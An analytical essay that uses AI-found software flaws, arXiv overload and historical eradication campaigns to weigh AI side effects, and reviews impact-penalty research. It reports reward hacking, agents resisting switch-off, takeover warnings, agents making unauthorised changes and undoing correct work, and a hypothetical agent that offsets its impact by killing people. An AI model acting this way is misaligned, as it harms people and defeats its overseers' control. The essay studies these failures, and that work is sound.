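By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities to the maintainers of 281 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. The maintainers had patched 97, or about 6%, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. They had patched 75 of the 530 most serious flaws, or about 14%. Six weeks is a short time to repair complicated software, so the maintainers may not yet have reached many of the rest. These counts also leave out flaws that partners fixed in their own products, for which there is no public total.

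Many maintainers are volunteers, and they were already dealing with a flood of worthless AI-generated bug reports. Several asked Anthropic to report its findings more slowly. This extra burden is a side effect, because Anthropic could have sent reports only as fast as maintainers could handle them, or sent more of them with a finished patch. When Anthropic later announced that it was extending the project to about 150 more organisations, it said it planned to shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them and getting the patches installed.

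Outsiders have had trouble checking the results. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier complained that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details of unpatched flaws, but not totals. The security company VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public ledger of findings after five months and found many discrepancies and misleading dates, though it still considered AI tools very valuable for finding flaws.

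In June the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on whether Mythos was a real advance. It found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend in exploiting flaws, which means turning them into working attacks, but that the practical gain in discovering flaws was unclear. Published vulnerabilities had risen sharply, but so had spending on the search, and an older model with a large enough budget would also have found more flaws. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also reported a step up over earlier models, at a time when all models were improving rapidly.

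If the trend had continued, other models would have matched Mythos at exploiting flaws by about November 2026. Restricting Mythos could therefore give defenders a head start of some months, but it could not permanently keep that skill from attackers.

### The PHP emergency

PHP is an open-source programming language that runs about 70% of websites. In August 2026 the security firm Calif found a critical flaw in it with the help of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, during an audit OpenAI paid for. Google's security team Wiz found the same flaw and another one some weeks later, according to *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026). Either flaw could let an attacker take control of a web server without a password. *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* (Sabin, 2026) reports that both had existed for decades.

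The repair took two months because it required major changes to PHP's engine, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws*. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* says that PHP's maintainers wrote the patches during that time, while security companies quietly prepared other protections. The maintainers scheduled the release for 21 October.

Details of the PHP flaw leaked a day before the scheduled security patch, according to Poireault (2026), in *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*. At least one attacker already knew about the flaw before the leak. One of the decoy servers Amazon runs to attract attacks had recorded an attempt to exploit it on 17 October, and Amazon could not tell how the attacker had learned of it. Tsai (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, collects this and later reports.

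British and EU cyber agencies advised organisations to take vulnerable systems offline, and Wikipedia's operators shut down some services until they had installed the patch. Many operators spent the day working out whether they used PHP and whether the fix had reached them, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026).

By the morning of 26 October, one laboratory had recorded more than 50,000 attempted attacks from over 600 addresses in 70 countries. Some succeeded against a researcher's decoy servers, which he had made easy to attack. But nobody had publicly confirmed a real victim, and the security company Palo Alto Networks had withdrawn a statement linking the flaws to a break-in at a European government agency, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*.

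That changed in November, when another group of researchers reported traces of what appeared to be a Chinese campaign that had used AI and one of the PHP flaws to take over 25 servers, including some in an environment linked to the US government. The takeovers are serious for the servers' owners, but 25 is a tiny fraction of the servers that run PHP.

Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the industry overreacted to what some people called "Black October". The quick response may have prevented the disaster people feared, as with Merton's self-defeating predictions. But the response can't fully explain the low number of victims. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, notes that many servers run outdated versions of PHP. Attackers did not take those over in large numbers either. The attack seems to have been hard to carry out on busy servers.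 The security firm Trail of Bits says it has built a reliable but unreleased version, so the low number of victims in October may be partly luck.

### What would have happened without the audits

The audits led directly to the PHP patches. Without the audits, someone else would probably have found the flaws before long, perhaps a criminal who would not have reported them. Wiz needed only a few weeks to find what Calif had found, and Calif used models that anyone could buy.

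Wiz's discovery is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because Wiz also used GPT-5.6 Sol, along with other AI tools. Calif thought its knowledge of PHP's history mattered more than the model, so an attacker with the same model but less expertise might have taken longer.

The audits also set off the leak, the shutdowns and most of the attacks on PHP in late October. The leak was a side effect, since tighter secrecy might have prevented it. Some of the danger comes with any repair, because a public patch shows attackers which part of the program was faulty. According to InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026), the computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy argues that AI agents can turn such clues into working attacks. This leaves much less time between when a flaw is announced and when attackers use it, so he wants maintainers to release patches faster.

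AI-assisted attacks were rising for other reasons too. On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The NCSC said they were using existing methods faster, more cheaply and more persistently, and that good security practice would stop nearly all of these methods.

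The PHP audit can't have started this rise, because the patches came out only in late October. Project Glasswing is also an unlikely cause, since the attackers were using cheap models and familiar methods. A better explanation for both the audits and the attacks is that AI models in general had become more capable. The NCSC had foreseen this effect of AI progress in an earlier report, which forecast that by 2027 AI would almost certainly increase attacks on systems without the latest security fixes.

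The audits' largest benefit is the hardest to measure, because each patch may have prevented break-ins but nobody can count attacks that never took place. Counting only the visible harm would undervalue the audits, but the number of patched flaws overstates the disasters prevented, since attackers never use most flaws.

### The flood of papers on arXiv

Many scientists post papers on the preprint server arXiv before journal review, and volunteer moderators check that each paper is suitable. Monthly submissions roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026, and moderators saw more "thin papers of narrow scope". On 1 October, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026) describes the limit as a stopgap in response to AI.

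Submissions reached 42,152 the following month, a record at the time, according to Times Higher Education. Nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without the cap, so it may still have slowed the growth. But it restricts only people who would otherwise submit more than two papers a month, so it doesn't limit growth that comes from more people submitting one or two.

Thousands of researchers used AI to write papers faster, and together they flooded arXiv without meaning to. Millions of farmers in Punjab similarly strained a shared water supply by each pumping more. Not all of the papers are bad, and some of the growth would have happened without AI. The cap also delays productive researchers along with careless ones.

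AI made reports and papers much easier to produce, but maintainers and moderators still had to check them. A project to cure diseases with AI could have the same problem if it produced candidate drugs faster than hospitals could test them.

### Faster rollout and delayed harm

The side effects of the historical campaigns took between a few months and about 40 years to attract attention. In the PHP emergency, researchers were able to count attacks by the hour because computers record the traffic they receive and an attack does its damage quickly.

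AI can speed up a programme's rollout without making harm to bodies and ecosystems appear any sooner. In Bangladesh, skin lesions typically appeared after about ten years of drinking water contaminated with arsenic. If a programme with a similar delay adds users at a steady pace over 30 years, a third of them will have started by the time the first ones fall ill. If AI shortens the rollout to ten years or less, all of them will have started by then.

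A slow campaign therefore gives people a chance to stop partway, even if they don't take it, as with the tube wells. A very fast rollout may not give them that chance. An AI system could in principle work out the whole plan quickly and then introduce it in stages, but someone would have to accept that people would go without the benefits in the meantime. The delay in the Green Revolution that Gollin and colleagues modelled shows how much people can lose by waiting.

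AI could also speed up detection by making tests cheaper or by searching medical records for unusual patterns. This would help most where the data already exist, so it would have done little for Bangladesh in the 1980s, when nobody was collecting data on arsenic in well water.

### Many copies of the same mistake

The historical campaigns varied from country to country, even when their planners wanted uniformity. China ignored some of WHO's malaria advice and did well. Pakistan stopped its type 2 polio outbreaks, while Nigeria did not. These differences let planners compare countries and kept some mistakes from spreading everywhere.

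Copies of one AI model share the same training, so they are likely to overlook the same things. Suppose ten reviewers check a plan, and each has a 30% chance of missing a particular danger. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million. If the reviewers are identical copies that reason in the same way, the chance that all ten miss it is still 30%.

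Real copies fall between these extremes, because they may receive different instructions or information. Using models from several companies should help, but two teams can easily end up relying on the same one, as Calif and Wiz did. Human experts can also miss the same problem. The judges in the Sutradhar case described a whole profession that saw no need to test for arsenic.

One clear advantage of using copies of a model is that a developer can correct a mistake in all of them at once, whereas WHO had to retrain people in one country after another.

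### Repair can be faster too

If AI systems can do harm faster than human campaigns, they may also help to undo it faster. GPEI withdrew the type 2 polio vaccine in 2016, and countries could not use the improved vaccine until 2021. By contrast, PHP's maintainers and their partners repaired a serious flaw in two months, and the hosting company DreamHost had patched its whole network by the day after the release.

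After the PHP emergency, OpenAI proposed using AI in the repair itself. Before releasing a patch, its developers would have advanced models look for ways around it and for similar flaws elsewhere (Zorz, 2026, *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*). This might have helped with the polio outbreaks, where the remedy itself caused new outbreaks and nobody had a quick way to test a better one.

But most repairs still depend on someone installing them. OpenAI has asked for advice on old versions that no longer receive updates, and on whether governments or operators should use a flaw to patch their own systems when they have lost normal access. It has also suggested that software could one day scan the whole internet constantly and either alert owners to flaws or patch their systems. Automatic patching would remove the delay that left so many servers exposed in October, but it would also remove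 a safeguard, because a faulty patch could break millions of systems before anyone noticed.

Software is unusually easy to repair because its makers can replace it remotely and often keep the old version. Nobody can do the same with a virus spreading among people or seed that farmers have saved. The speed of the PHP repair is therefore weak evidence of how quickly anyone could reverse a mistake in medicine or agriculture.

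### How well AI models forecast

An AI system that could predict the results of its own plans would be much safer to use on a large task. The Forecasting Research Institute tests models on questions about future events. It scores them by the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, so 0 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 0.25. In *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025), the best model scored 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. The institute calculated that models would match superforecasters in about November 2026 if they kept improving at the same rate, with a range of December 2025 to January 2028.

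Models also do well at predicting the results of social experiments. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 descriptions of 70 survey experiments, with more than 100,000 American participants in total, and asked it to predict the responses. The correlation between the predicted and actual effects was 0.85. It was just as high for studies that were unpublished when the model was trained, so the model was not just recalling published results. A high correlation means the model could tell larger effects from smaller ones, but its estimates could still all be too large.

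Experiments in real settings are a harder test. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, used AI to predict the results of 319 field experiments from economics journals, and 78% of the predictions were correct. Accuracy varied a great deal by topic and depended partly on whether an experiment involved gender, ethnicity or social norms.

These results are impressive, and newer models are probably better. But in each test, a person had already chosen the question. In 1975, a model might have given a good answer to "Will tube wells in Bangladesh contain too much arsenic?", but nobody would have asked it. The tests also cover short periods, while falling groundwater in Punjab took decades to become obvious. Someone could ask a model to list possible side effects and estimate the chance of each, but checking whether the list was complete would take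 years.

An accurate forecast helps only if it reaches people who can act on it. A better model might have predicted the poor response to the polio outbreaks, but the vaccine would still have been missing.

### Wrong aims or slow institutions

WHO's staff sometimes chose bad methods, but they did want to end malaria. An AI system might not share the goal of the people who give it a task. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". *'Sock puppets'* (Forbes Australia, 2026) reports his worry that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to cheat the grading.

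Human organisations can also pursue a score at the expense of its purpose, as UNICEF did with its count of "safe" wells. But UNICEF's staff didn't want to poison anyone, and they helped deal with the arsenic once they knew about it. An AI system that pursued only the score would have a reason to stop people from testing the water.

None of the five campaigns involved anything like this, so they can't show whether Christiano is right. The software audits can't either, because people chose the targets, confirmed the flaws and released the patches. Nobody was trying to hide the harms in the historical cases, so those cases probably make detection look easier than it would be with an AI system that was trying to hide the harm it caused.

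In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to change society less suddenly. They agree that it will transform society and that its abilities will keep improving quickly, perhaps with AI doing much of the research. But they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on how quickly AI improves. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones.

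The software case supports much of this. It is fairly easy to check whether a flaw is real, and AI became very good at finding flaws. Patching them depended on overworked maintainers and on operators who did not know what software they were running. Judging the side effects of a large plan is more open-ended, so AI systems may become able to carry out such plans before they can judge the side effects equally well.

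However, slow institutions hold back benefits more than harms. A patch protects people only after maintainers write it and thousands of operators install it, but an attacker can act without permission and needs only one neglected server. The attacks the NCSC described in November had increased within about three months.

The two views differ most on whether an AI system would have to wait for institutions. Kapoor and his co-authors want to reform institutions and make society more resilient, which they call the most neglected defence against AI risks. Better-maintained servers and faster patching would help even if Christiano is right, because they would also make it harder for an AI system to break in. But they would not be enough against a system that the operators had already trusted to do the patching.

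## Would a penalty on impact have limited the damage?

An impact penalty is attractive because it might prevent harms that nobody has thought to list. No one has tried one on anything as large as a vaccination campaign. But we know roughly what each of the historical campaigns changed, so we can consider what an AI system with such a penalty would have done in the planners' place.

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give a formula that covers most versions of the idea:

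R(s) = T(s) − λ × d(s, b)

Here s is the state of the world, and T(s) is the reward the designers specify for the task. The baseline, b, is the state they compare s with, d measures how far s is from b, and λ (lambda) sets how heavily that distance counts. The designers choose b, d and λ separately.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives two examples that help explain the formula. An agent that has to cross a room should not break a vase in its path, but an agent that has to make an omelette must break some eggs. The formula can distinguish these cases without a rule about vases or eggs. An agent that walks around the vase loses only a little reward, so even a modest penalty makes the detour worthwhile. An agent that leaves the eggs whole would lose the entire reward for the omelette.

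*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) proposes giving an agent a preference for methods with fewer side effects, or a limited "budget" of impact for the task, without trying to prevent all impact.

### Choosing the baseline

The simplest baseline is the world as it was when the agent started. But this gives the agent a reason to prevent every change, including changes people make. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent in a sushi restaurant that takes a dish off the conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it, because eating it can't be undone.

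The inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had never done anything. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But this baseline encourages offsetting. Suppose a vase is about to fall off a conveyor belt, and the agent earns a reward for lifting it to safety. The vase breaks in the baseline, so after collecting the reward, the agent can reduce its penalty by putting the vase back on the belt.

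The stepwise inaction baseline is what would happen if the agent did nothing instead of taking its latest action, given everything it had already done. Once the vase is off the belt, it is safe in the baseline too, so the agent has no reason to break it. To catch delayed effects, the agent compares two simulated futures, one in which it takes the action and one in which it doesn't.

This solution has its own flaw, which *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) illustrates with another vase. An agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase in the house unless the agent closes the door again. The agent receives the penalty for the broken vase when it opens the door. After that, the baseline includes the broken vase, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door.

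Closing the door is also a form of offsetting, but one that people want. Lindner and colleagues conclude that no existing baseline allows the offsetting people want while preventing the kind they don't. They also point out that doing nothing isn't always safe. If an AI system is driving a car, stopping all action will probably cause a crash. Stopping a malaria campaign can be similarly dangerous once people have lost their immunity.

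### Measuring the change

One way to measure deviation is by whether the agent could still return to the baseline. On this measure, any irreversible action receives the maximum penalty, so an agent that has already broken one vase gets no further penalty for breaking a hundred.

Relative reachability avoids this by considering every state the world could be in:

d(s, b) = (1/N) × Σ max(r(b, x) − r(s, x), 0)

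N is the number of possible states, and r(b, x) is how easily the agent could reach state x from the baseline, on a scale from 0 to 1. For each state x, the formula takes r(b, x) and subtracts how easily the agent could reach x from the actual state. It counts any gain as zero and averages the losses over all N states.

Suppose a room contains only a vase and a plate, and each can be whole or broken. That makes four states, and the agent can reach all of them while both objects are whole. After the vase breaks, it can reach only two, so the deviation is 2/4, or 0.5. If both break, it can reach only one and the deviation is 0.75, so the penalty increases with the number of objects broken, as it should.

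*Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) describes a related measure, attainable utility, which counts any change in the agent's ability to pursue a range of goals and so also discourages the agent from gaining power.

### Setting λ

If the penalty's weight, λ, is too low, the penalty makes no difference, and if it is too high, the agent does nothing. The obvious method is to start high and lower λ until the agent begins to do something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, warn that this may not be safe. The designers might lower λ a million times while the agent does nothing, and the next reduction might skip the useful range and make the agent dangerous. There may be no useful range if people would react strongly to anything the AI did, since every visible action would then have a large impact.

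### A toy smallpox campaign

The following example applies the formula to the eradication of smallpox. All the numbers are invented.

A careful campaign to end smallpox earns a task reward of 100 points, and a careless one earns 110 because it finishes sooner. The deviation that the agent measures from the inaction baseline has three parts. The disappearance of the disease counts for 60, the larger population for 35, and everything else the campaign changes for 5 if it is careful or 10 if it is careless.

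The agent could also follow an offsetting plan, running the careful campaign and then killing as many people as it saved. This removes the 35 points for population, because the deviation measure includes the total number of people but not who they are.

| Plan | Task reward | Deviation | Score at λ = 0.5 | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
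| Careful campaign | 100 | 100 | 50 | 0 | −100 |
| Careless campaign | 110 | 105 | 57.5 | 5 | −100 |
| Careful campaign with offsetting | 100 | 65 | 67.5 | 35 | −30 |

The agent never chooses the careful campaign, whatever the value of λ. With no penalty, it chooses the careless one, which earns more. With any penalty, offsetting scores higher than the careful campaign. When λ is above about 1.5, doing nothing scores highest.

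Removing the offsetting plan from the list doesn't help. The careful campaign beats the careless one only if λ is above 2, because the penalty on the careless campaign's 5 extra points of deviation has to outweigh its 10 extra points of reward. But doing nothing beats the careful campaign once λ is above 1, because most of the deviation comes from the success itself. A penalty strong enough to discourage carelessness therefore rules out the careful campaign too.

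If carelessness gained the agent only 2 points instead of 10, any λ between 0.4 and 1 would make the careful campaign score higher than both the careless one and doing nothing. The penalty can therefore work when the agent gives up little reward by being careful. The offsetting problem is harder to fix, because it arises whenever the agent can cancel a large change by making a smaller one.

The stepwise baseline would remove the reason to kill anyone, since the people saved would already be part of the baseline. It would still penalise the campaign for saving them. It would also give the agent no reason to deal with mpox after countries stopped vaccinating. Watching for mpox, like closing the door, was an attempt to limit later damage from a step already taken.

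### The other side effects

Eradication is meant to be irreversible, and relative reachability penalises it for being so. The world can no longer reach any state in which smallpox circulates, and the penalty for losing those states is the same as if they were worth keeping. An agent could reduce the penalty by storing the virus, because someone could use it to bring the disease back. The agent would therefore have had a reason to preserve laboratory stocks while WHO was trying to get rid of them.

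Lindner and colleagues describe the same weakness using an agent that runs a chemical plant and is penalized according to the mass of waste the plant releases. The agent might choose a process that makes a little toxic waste over one that makes a lot of harmless waste. Raising λ would not help, because the agent would shut the plant down before it switched to the harmless process.

Arsenic poses a different problem. As Naiff and Goel stress, an agent calculates its impact with its own model of the world, so it receives no penalty for a poison that the model leaves out. Armstrong and Levinstein propose tracking millions or billions of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. An AI system taking over the world could hardly avoid disturbing some of them. But this method is meant to catch sweeping changes, and millions of contaminated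 wells would not have changed the air pressure in Dhaka.

Mpox is a difficult case for an impact penalty because of the time involved. Simulations of the future have to stop at some point or give later effects less weight. In one version from Krakovna and colleagues' 2018 paper, each step into the future counts for a fixed fraction of the one before. If a step is a year and the fraction is 0.9, a permanent change that begins after 25 years has 0.9²⁵, or about 7%, of the weight of one that begins immediately. No one measured the rise in mpox well until about 25 years after smallpox vaccination ended.

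With a fraction of 0.99, the weight would be about 78%. But a longer horizon also brings in more irrelevant changes. Naiff and Goel repeat an extreme example in which an AI system's actions slightly unbalance the Earth and, over a billion years, shift the orbits of the planets. If impact were measured by the mass moved, this would be a far greater impact than killing everyone.

In the polio case, the planners' model included the right danger but predicted that outbreaks would be few and short. An agent relying on the same forecast would have calculated a small penalty for withdrawing the type 2 vaccine. The penalty formula takes the forecast as an input, so it can't correct a bad one.

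Relative reachability does better with groundwater depletion and DDT resistance. Both reduce what people can do later, such as irrigating a field cheaply or killing mosquitoes with DDT, and the penalty would grow as the water table fell or the resistance spread. But no single farmer in Punjab had much effect on the water table, and Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge that many low-impact AI systems could likewise have a large impact together. Arbital describes another case, in which two systems share a task and each would finish it if the other stopped. Each can count its own impact as close to zero because the task would get done without it.

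### Exempting what belongs to the task

The most direct fix is to stop penalising task consequences. In the toy example, suppose the designers exempt the end of smallpox and the larger population, but still penalise any attempt to cancel the population gain. The careful campaign then has a deviation of 5, the careless one 10 and the offsetting plan 40. Any λ between 2 and 20 makes the careful campaign the best choice, but almost all of this improvement comes from the designers knowing which consequences to exempt.

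As Yudkowsky objected, exempting every consequence of success from the penalty is too permissive. For smallpox eradication, it would exempt the mpox outbreaks that followed the end of vaccination.

Lindner and colleagues suggest drawing a graph of causes and effects and following the arrows from a task's goal to find the task's consequences. The graph would show that mpox is connected to eradication, but it could not show where to stop following the arrows. Like mpox, a larger population is several steps away from the last case of smallpox.

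One option discussed on Arbital is to permit a short list of effects and penalize all others. This would have suited the smallpox campaign fairly well. The planners could have permitted an end to vaccination without permitting a rise in mpox, which would have given an agent a reason to keep watching for mpox or to develop a safer vaccine. The agent would have needed to forecast the rise, but the Global Commission did that in 1980.

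Designers can also protect the task's results through the reward. Krakovna and colleagues suggest in their 2020 paper that designers could use the inaction baseline, which gives the agent a reason to close the door, and keep giving the reward as long as the task stays done. The agent would then lose reward if it put the vase back on the belt.

An agent rewarded for each year without smallpox could still kill people to return the population to what it would have been without eradication. It would lose no reward, because smallpox would stay gone. The designers would also have to reward it for the survival of the people it had saved. Lindner and colleagues add that a continuing reward gives an agent a reason to avoid being switched off, and that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also outweigh the penalty for real side effects.

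### Targeted exceptions

Armstrong and Levinstein accept that a low-impact AI might be useless unless its designers allow some impact. They propose three ways to allow this impact without also allowing every other kind.

The designers could exempt the content of one message from the penalty. An AI system might then design a vaccine and send out the formula without penalty, but it would be penalized for anything else it did, such as taking over computers. This would confine the danger to the message, but it would not make the vaccine safe. Sabin's oral polio vaccine would have escaped the penalty, since its side effects came from the vaccine itself.

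They could also exempt the success of the task. In the paper's example, the owners of an AI system ask it for investment advice and plan to announce a year later whether the advice was good. The system has to keep the world close to how it would be if the owners had made the same announcement after following advice that did not come from an AI. This deals with offsetting, because the task also succeeded in the world used for comparison.

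For smallpox, the method would compare the AI's results with a world in which people had eradicated the disease themselves. A larger population would be normal in that world, so the AI would not be penalized for it, but the same is true of the rise in mpox. The method also requires that success without the AI be reasonably likely, which may not be the case for a task nobody has managed, such as ending cancer.

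The third proposal uses two AI systems to aim a laser at an asteroid. One calculates the horizontal coordinate and the other the vertical. The designers build each system to evaluate only what would happen if the other were switched off. The laser would then miss, so each system can give its correct coordinate and still rate its impact as low. With both systems running, the laser hits the asteroid. The method fails if either system can observe that the other is running, so it would not suit a campaign that sends agents into thousands of villages.

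### Rewarding future options

Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 paper replaces the penalty with a bonus for keeping options open. The bonus depends on how well the agent could carry out other tasks later, starting from the world it leaves behind. An agent that breaks the vase gets a smaller bonus because it can no longer put flowers in it. To stop the agent from taking the customer's sushi just to keep some future task possible, the method ignores tasks that would have been impossible if the agent had done nothing.

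The researchers tested this in gridworlds, small simulated worlds made of squares. In one set, the agent had to collect coins, and it could save time by pushing boxes against walls, a move it could not undo. An agent with a bonus for reversible behaviour did as much damage as one with no safeguard, because collecting the coins was already irreversible and the agent lost its bonus whether or not it pushed the boxes. The future-task agent went around the boxes.

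The exact method ran out of memory in the largest of these worlds, which had three boxes. An approximate version caused about one side effect per round there, compared with three for the agent with no safeguard. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) used larger simulated worlds, full of patterns that grow and change by themselves, and found that a very simple penalty produced safe behaviour only in limited situations. This suggests that success in a tiny world may not carry over to a complicated one, though it is not direct evidence against the more careful methods.

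In the historical cases, the penalty's effect would have depended on which future tasks the designers included. Including "irrigate this field in 2020" would have protected Punjab's groundwater, and "control an outbreak of type 2 polio" would have protected the vaccine supply. In the experiments, the possible tasks covered every state the world could be in. A real-world version of that list would include tasks that need circulating smallpox, which eradication would make impossible. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning the mix of tasks from human feedback. That seems sensible, but including "drink from this well" would not have protected anyone in Bangladesh while the people giving the feedback thought the water was safe.

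### Asking the operators

An impact measure might be more useful for deciding what to ask people than for deciding what to do. Arbital suggests that an AI system could list the large effects of its plan in order of size, so that its operators know about all of them before giving permission. Lindner and colleagues propose treating a high penalty as a sign that the designer should give feedback. Consulting the operators would avoid the worst results of the toy example, because they could approve the larger population and reject the killings.

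The method would help most with large, predictable effects that the planners are overlooking. Falling groundwater in Punjab is probably the best example. The method would have helped less with mpox or DDT resistance, which the planners already knew about, and not at all with arsenic. People can also answer only so many questions. A plan that affects a billion people could produce a very long list, and ranking the effects by size would put population growth far above a few dozen cases of a rare disease in Zaire.

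### Low impact or fewer side effects?

Some researchers think low impact is the wrong aim, because the point of building very capable AI is to have a large, beneficial impact. They would rather discourage only the changes that a task doesn't need. Amodei and colleagues went further and said there was no need to avoid a side effect that everyone likes, because they saw avoiding side effects as a stand-in for not harming other people's interests.

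The campaigns support this view. Smallpox vaccination also protected people against mpox, and higher harvests seem to have led to smaller families. A penalty on every change would have penalized both benefits. Lindner and colleagues raise the same objection, using the example of an agent that finds a free way to remove carbon dioxide from the air while doing something else. The penalty would discourage the agent from using that method.

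The usual argument for penalising all change is weaker for ambitious tasks. It holds that people have already arranged much of the world to suit themselves, so a random change is more likely to hurt than help. This is a better reason to protect the furniture in an office than to preserve a world with smallpox in it, and people are likely to give AI ambitious tasks precisely where they dislike how things are. Designers could try to penalise only bad changes, but then they would have to tell the system which changes are bad, which a general penalty on impact was supposed to make unnecessary.

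### Limits that people use on large projects

People who run large projects seldom try to measure a project's total effect on the world. Instead, they introduce it in stages, agree on what would make them stop, and pay someone to monitor the effects. Drug companies, for example, try a new medicine on a small group before giving it to thousands of people, and many trials have rules for stopping early if the medicine harms too many participants.

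A staged rollout can reveal harm that nobody predicted, which an impact penalty can't do. If Bangladesh had started with a few districts and doctors had examined the villagers regularly, they might have noticed the skin lesions before millions more families had wells. But everyone else would have waited at least another decade, and children would have kept dying from dirty water in the meantime.

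The early stages also have to be large enough to show rare harms, and the choice of places matters. The specialists who evaluated the polio switch want future withdrawals to begin where the risk is lowest. This limits the harm to the first regions, but a good result there is only weak evidence that the others will do well. Most of South-East Asia did well after the 2016 switch, while Nigeria and the Congo did not.

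Some projects are hard to divide. For example, countries had to withdraw the type 2 vaccine together to protect one another.

Stopping rules need a measurement that reflects the real danger, which Sri Lanka's low count of malaria cases did not. They also need a fallback, and even with a clear threshold for failure, GPEI could not easily have returned to the old polio vaccine. Stopping rules therefore share a weakness with the inaction baseline, since both assume that stopping is safe.

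Monitoring needs funding for as long as the danger lasts. Monkeypox surveillance was scheduled to end on a set date, regardless of how much immunity the population had lost. If WHO had committed to continuing it until three quarters of people in the Congo had no vaccination scar, it would have run until about 2010 and recorded the whole rise in cases that Rimoin's team had to reconstruct from two surveys. Denmark did better with iodine, partly because it began monitoring early enough to record a baseline.

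Operators could put all three limits on an AI system without solving the problem of measuring impact. But they would have to run the checks themselves, because a system rewarded for reaching the next stage has an incentive to make the results look good.

### Limits on language-model agents

Since 2025, researchers have tested more modest limits on language-model agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. The researchers listed in advance the changes the user had authorised, and counted every other change as collateral damage. For example, an agent asked to answer a customer's email about an outage might also add a comment to an internal record of the problem.

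The agents made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of all runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal. The second figure is misleading because the test automatically counted the goal as met when a request was deliberately unclear. On clear requests, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorised change. A model's success rate was a poor guide to how often it made unauthorised changes. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 each met the goal about 88% of the time, but GPT-5.4 made unauthorised changes in 7.5% of its runs and DeepSeek in 23.9%. Newer models may do better.

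The unclear requests are relevant to the idea of asking the operators, because the agents had instructions to ask a question if a request was ambiguous. In 38.8% of these cases, they made a change without asking. They skipped the question much more often when the records were linked, as records would be in any large project.

A list of authorised changes works well for an email, but someone has to write it, and it records what is permitted, not what is harmful. A penalty based on the list would therefore count a helpful change as damage if nobody had authorised it, and would ignore any harm caused by an authorised change.

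In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) trained a small model to work at a command line, with a penalty each time it took one of a set of destructive actions, such as deleting a database. Harmful actions fell from 3.71 per attempt to 0.66. The model also took about three times as many useful actions as before, so it hadn't simply become passive. It rarely completed its tasks either way, so this experiment can't show whether the penalty would hold back a capable agent. In another experiment, training with the penalty and no reward for the task produced a model that never succeeded, much as a very high λ would.

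This is the list of forbidden harms that low-impact research was meant to replace. It worked because a computer can easily recognise a command that deletes a database. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) stays closer to the original formula but raises λ after each observed failure and lowers it after safe actions. This works only if failures show up quickly.

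Other researchers have put the limit outside the model. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) describes agents that undo correct work after a user falsely accuses them of a mistake. The researchers added a gate that blocked deletions and other destructive steps until the agent cited evidence or the user confirmed a second time. Unnecessary corrections fell from about 42% to 12%. A written rule requiring evidence, which the agent could have ignored, reduced them to about 13%.

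A gate of this kind needs a way to recognise irreversible steps. *POLAR* (2026) scores each planned action by how far another action could reverse it. An action scores zero if it uses something up for good or has effects outside the system. Most of the important steps in an eradication campaign would score zero, and people would have to approve each one.

*Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) found that agents behaved more safely when they could choose to quit a task. Quitting office work early is usually harmless, but quitting a malaria campaign halfway through could be the most dangerous choice.

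*Revisable by Design* (2026) argues that a better model can't remove the consequences of an irreversible step once an agent has taken it. If 80% of the actions in a task are easy to undo, an agent that takes 20 steps will take, on average, about four that are not. The paper recommends delaying those steps or changing the tools so that fewer are irreversible. Virologists did something similar when they redesigned the type 2 polio vaccine, but by then the old one had been causing outbreaks for years.

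## How to judge a success that also did harm

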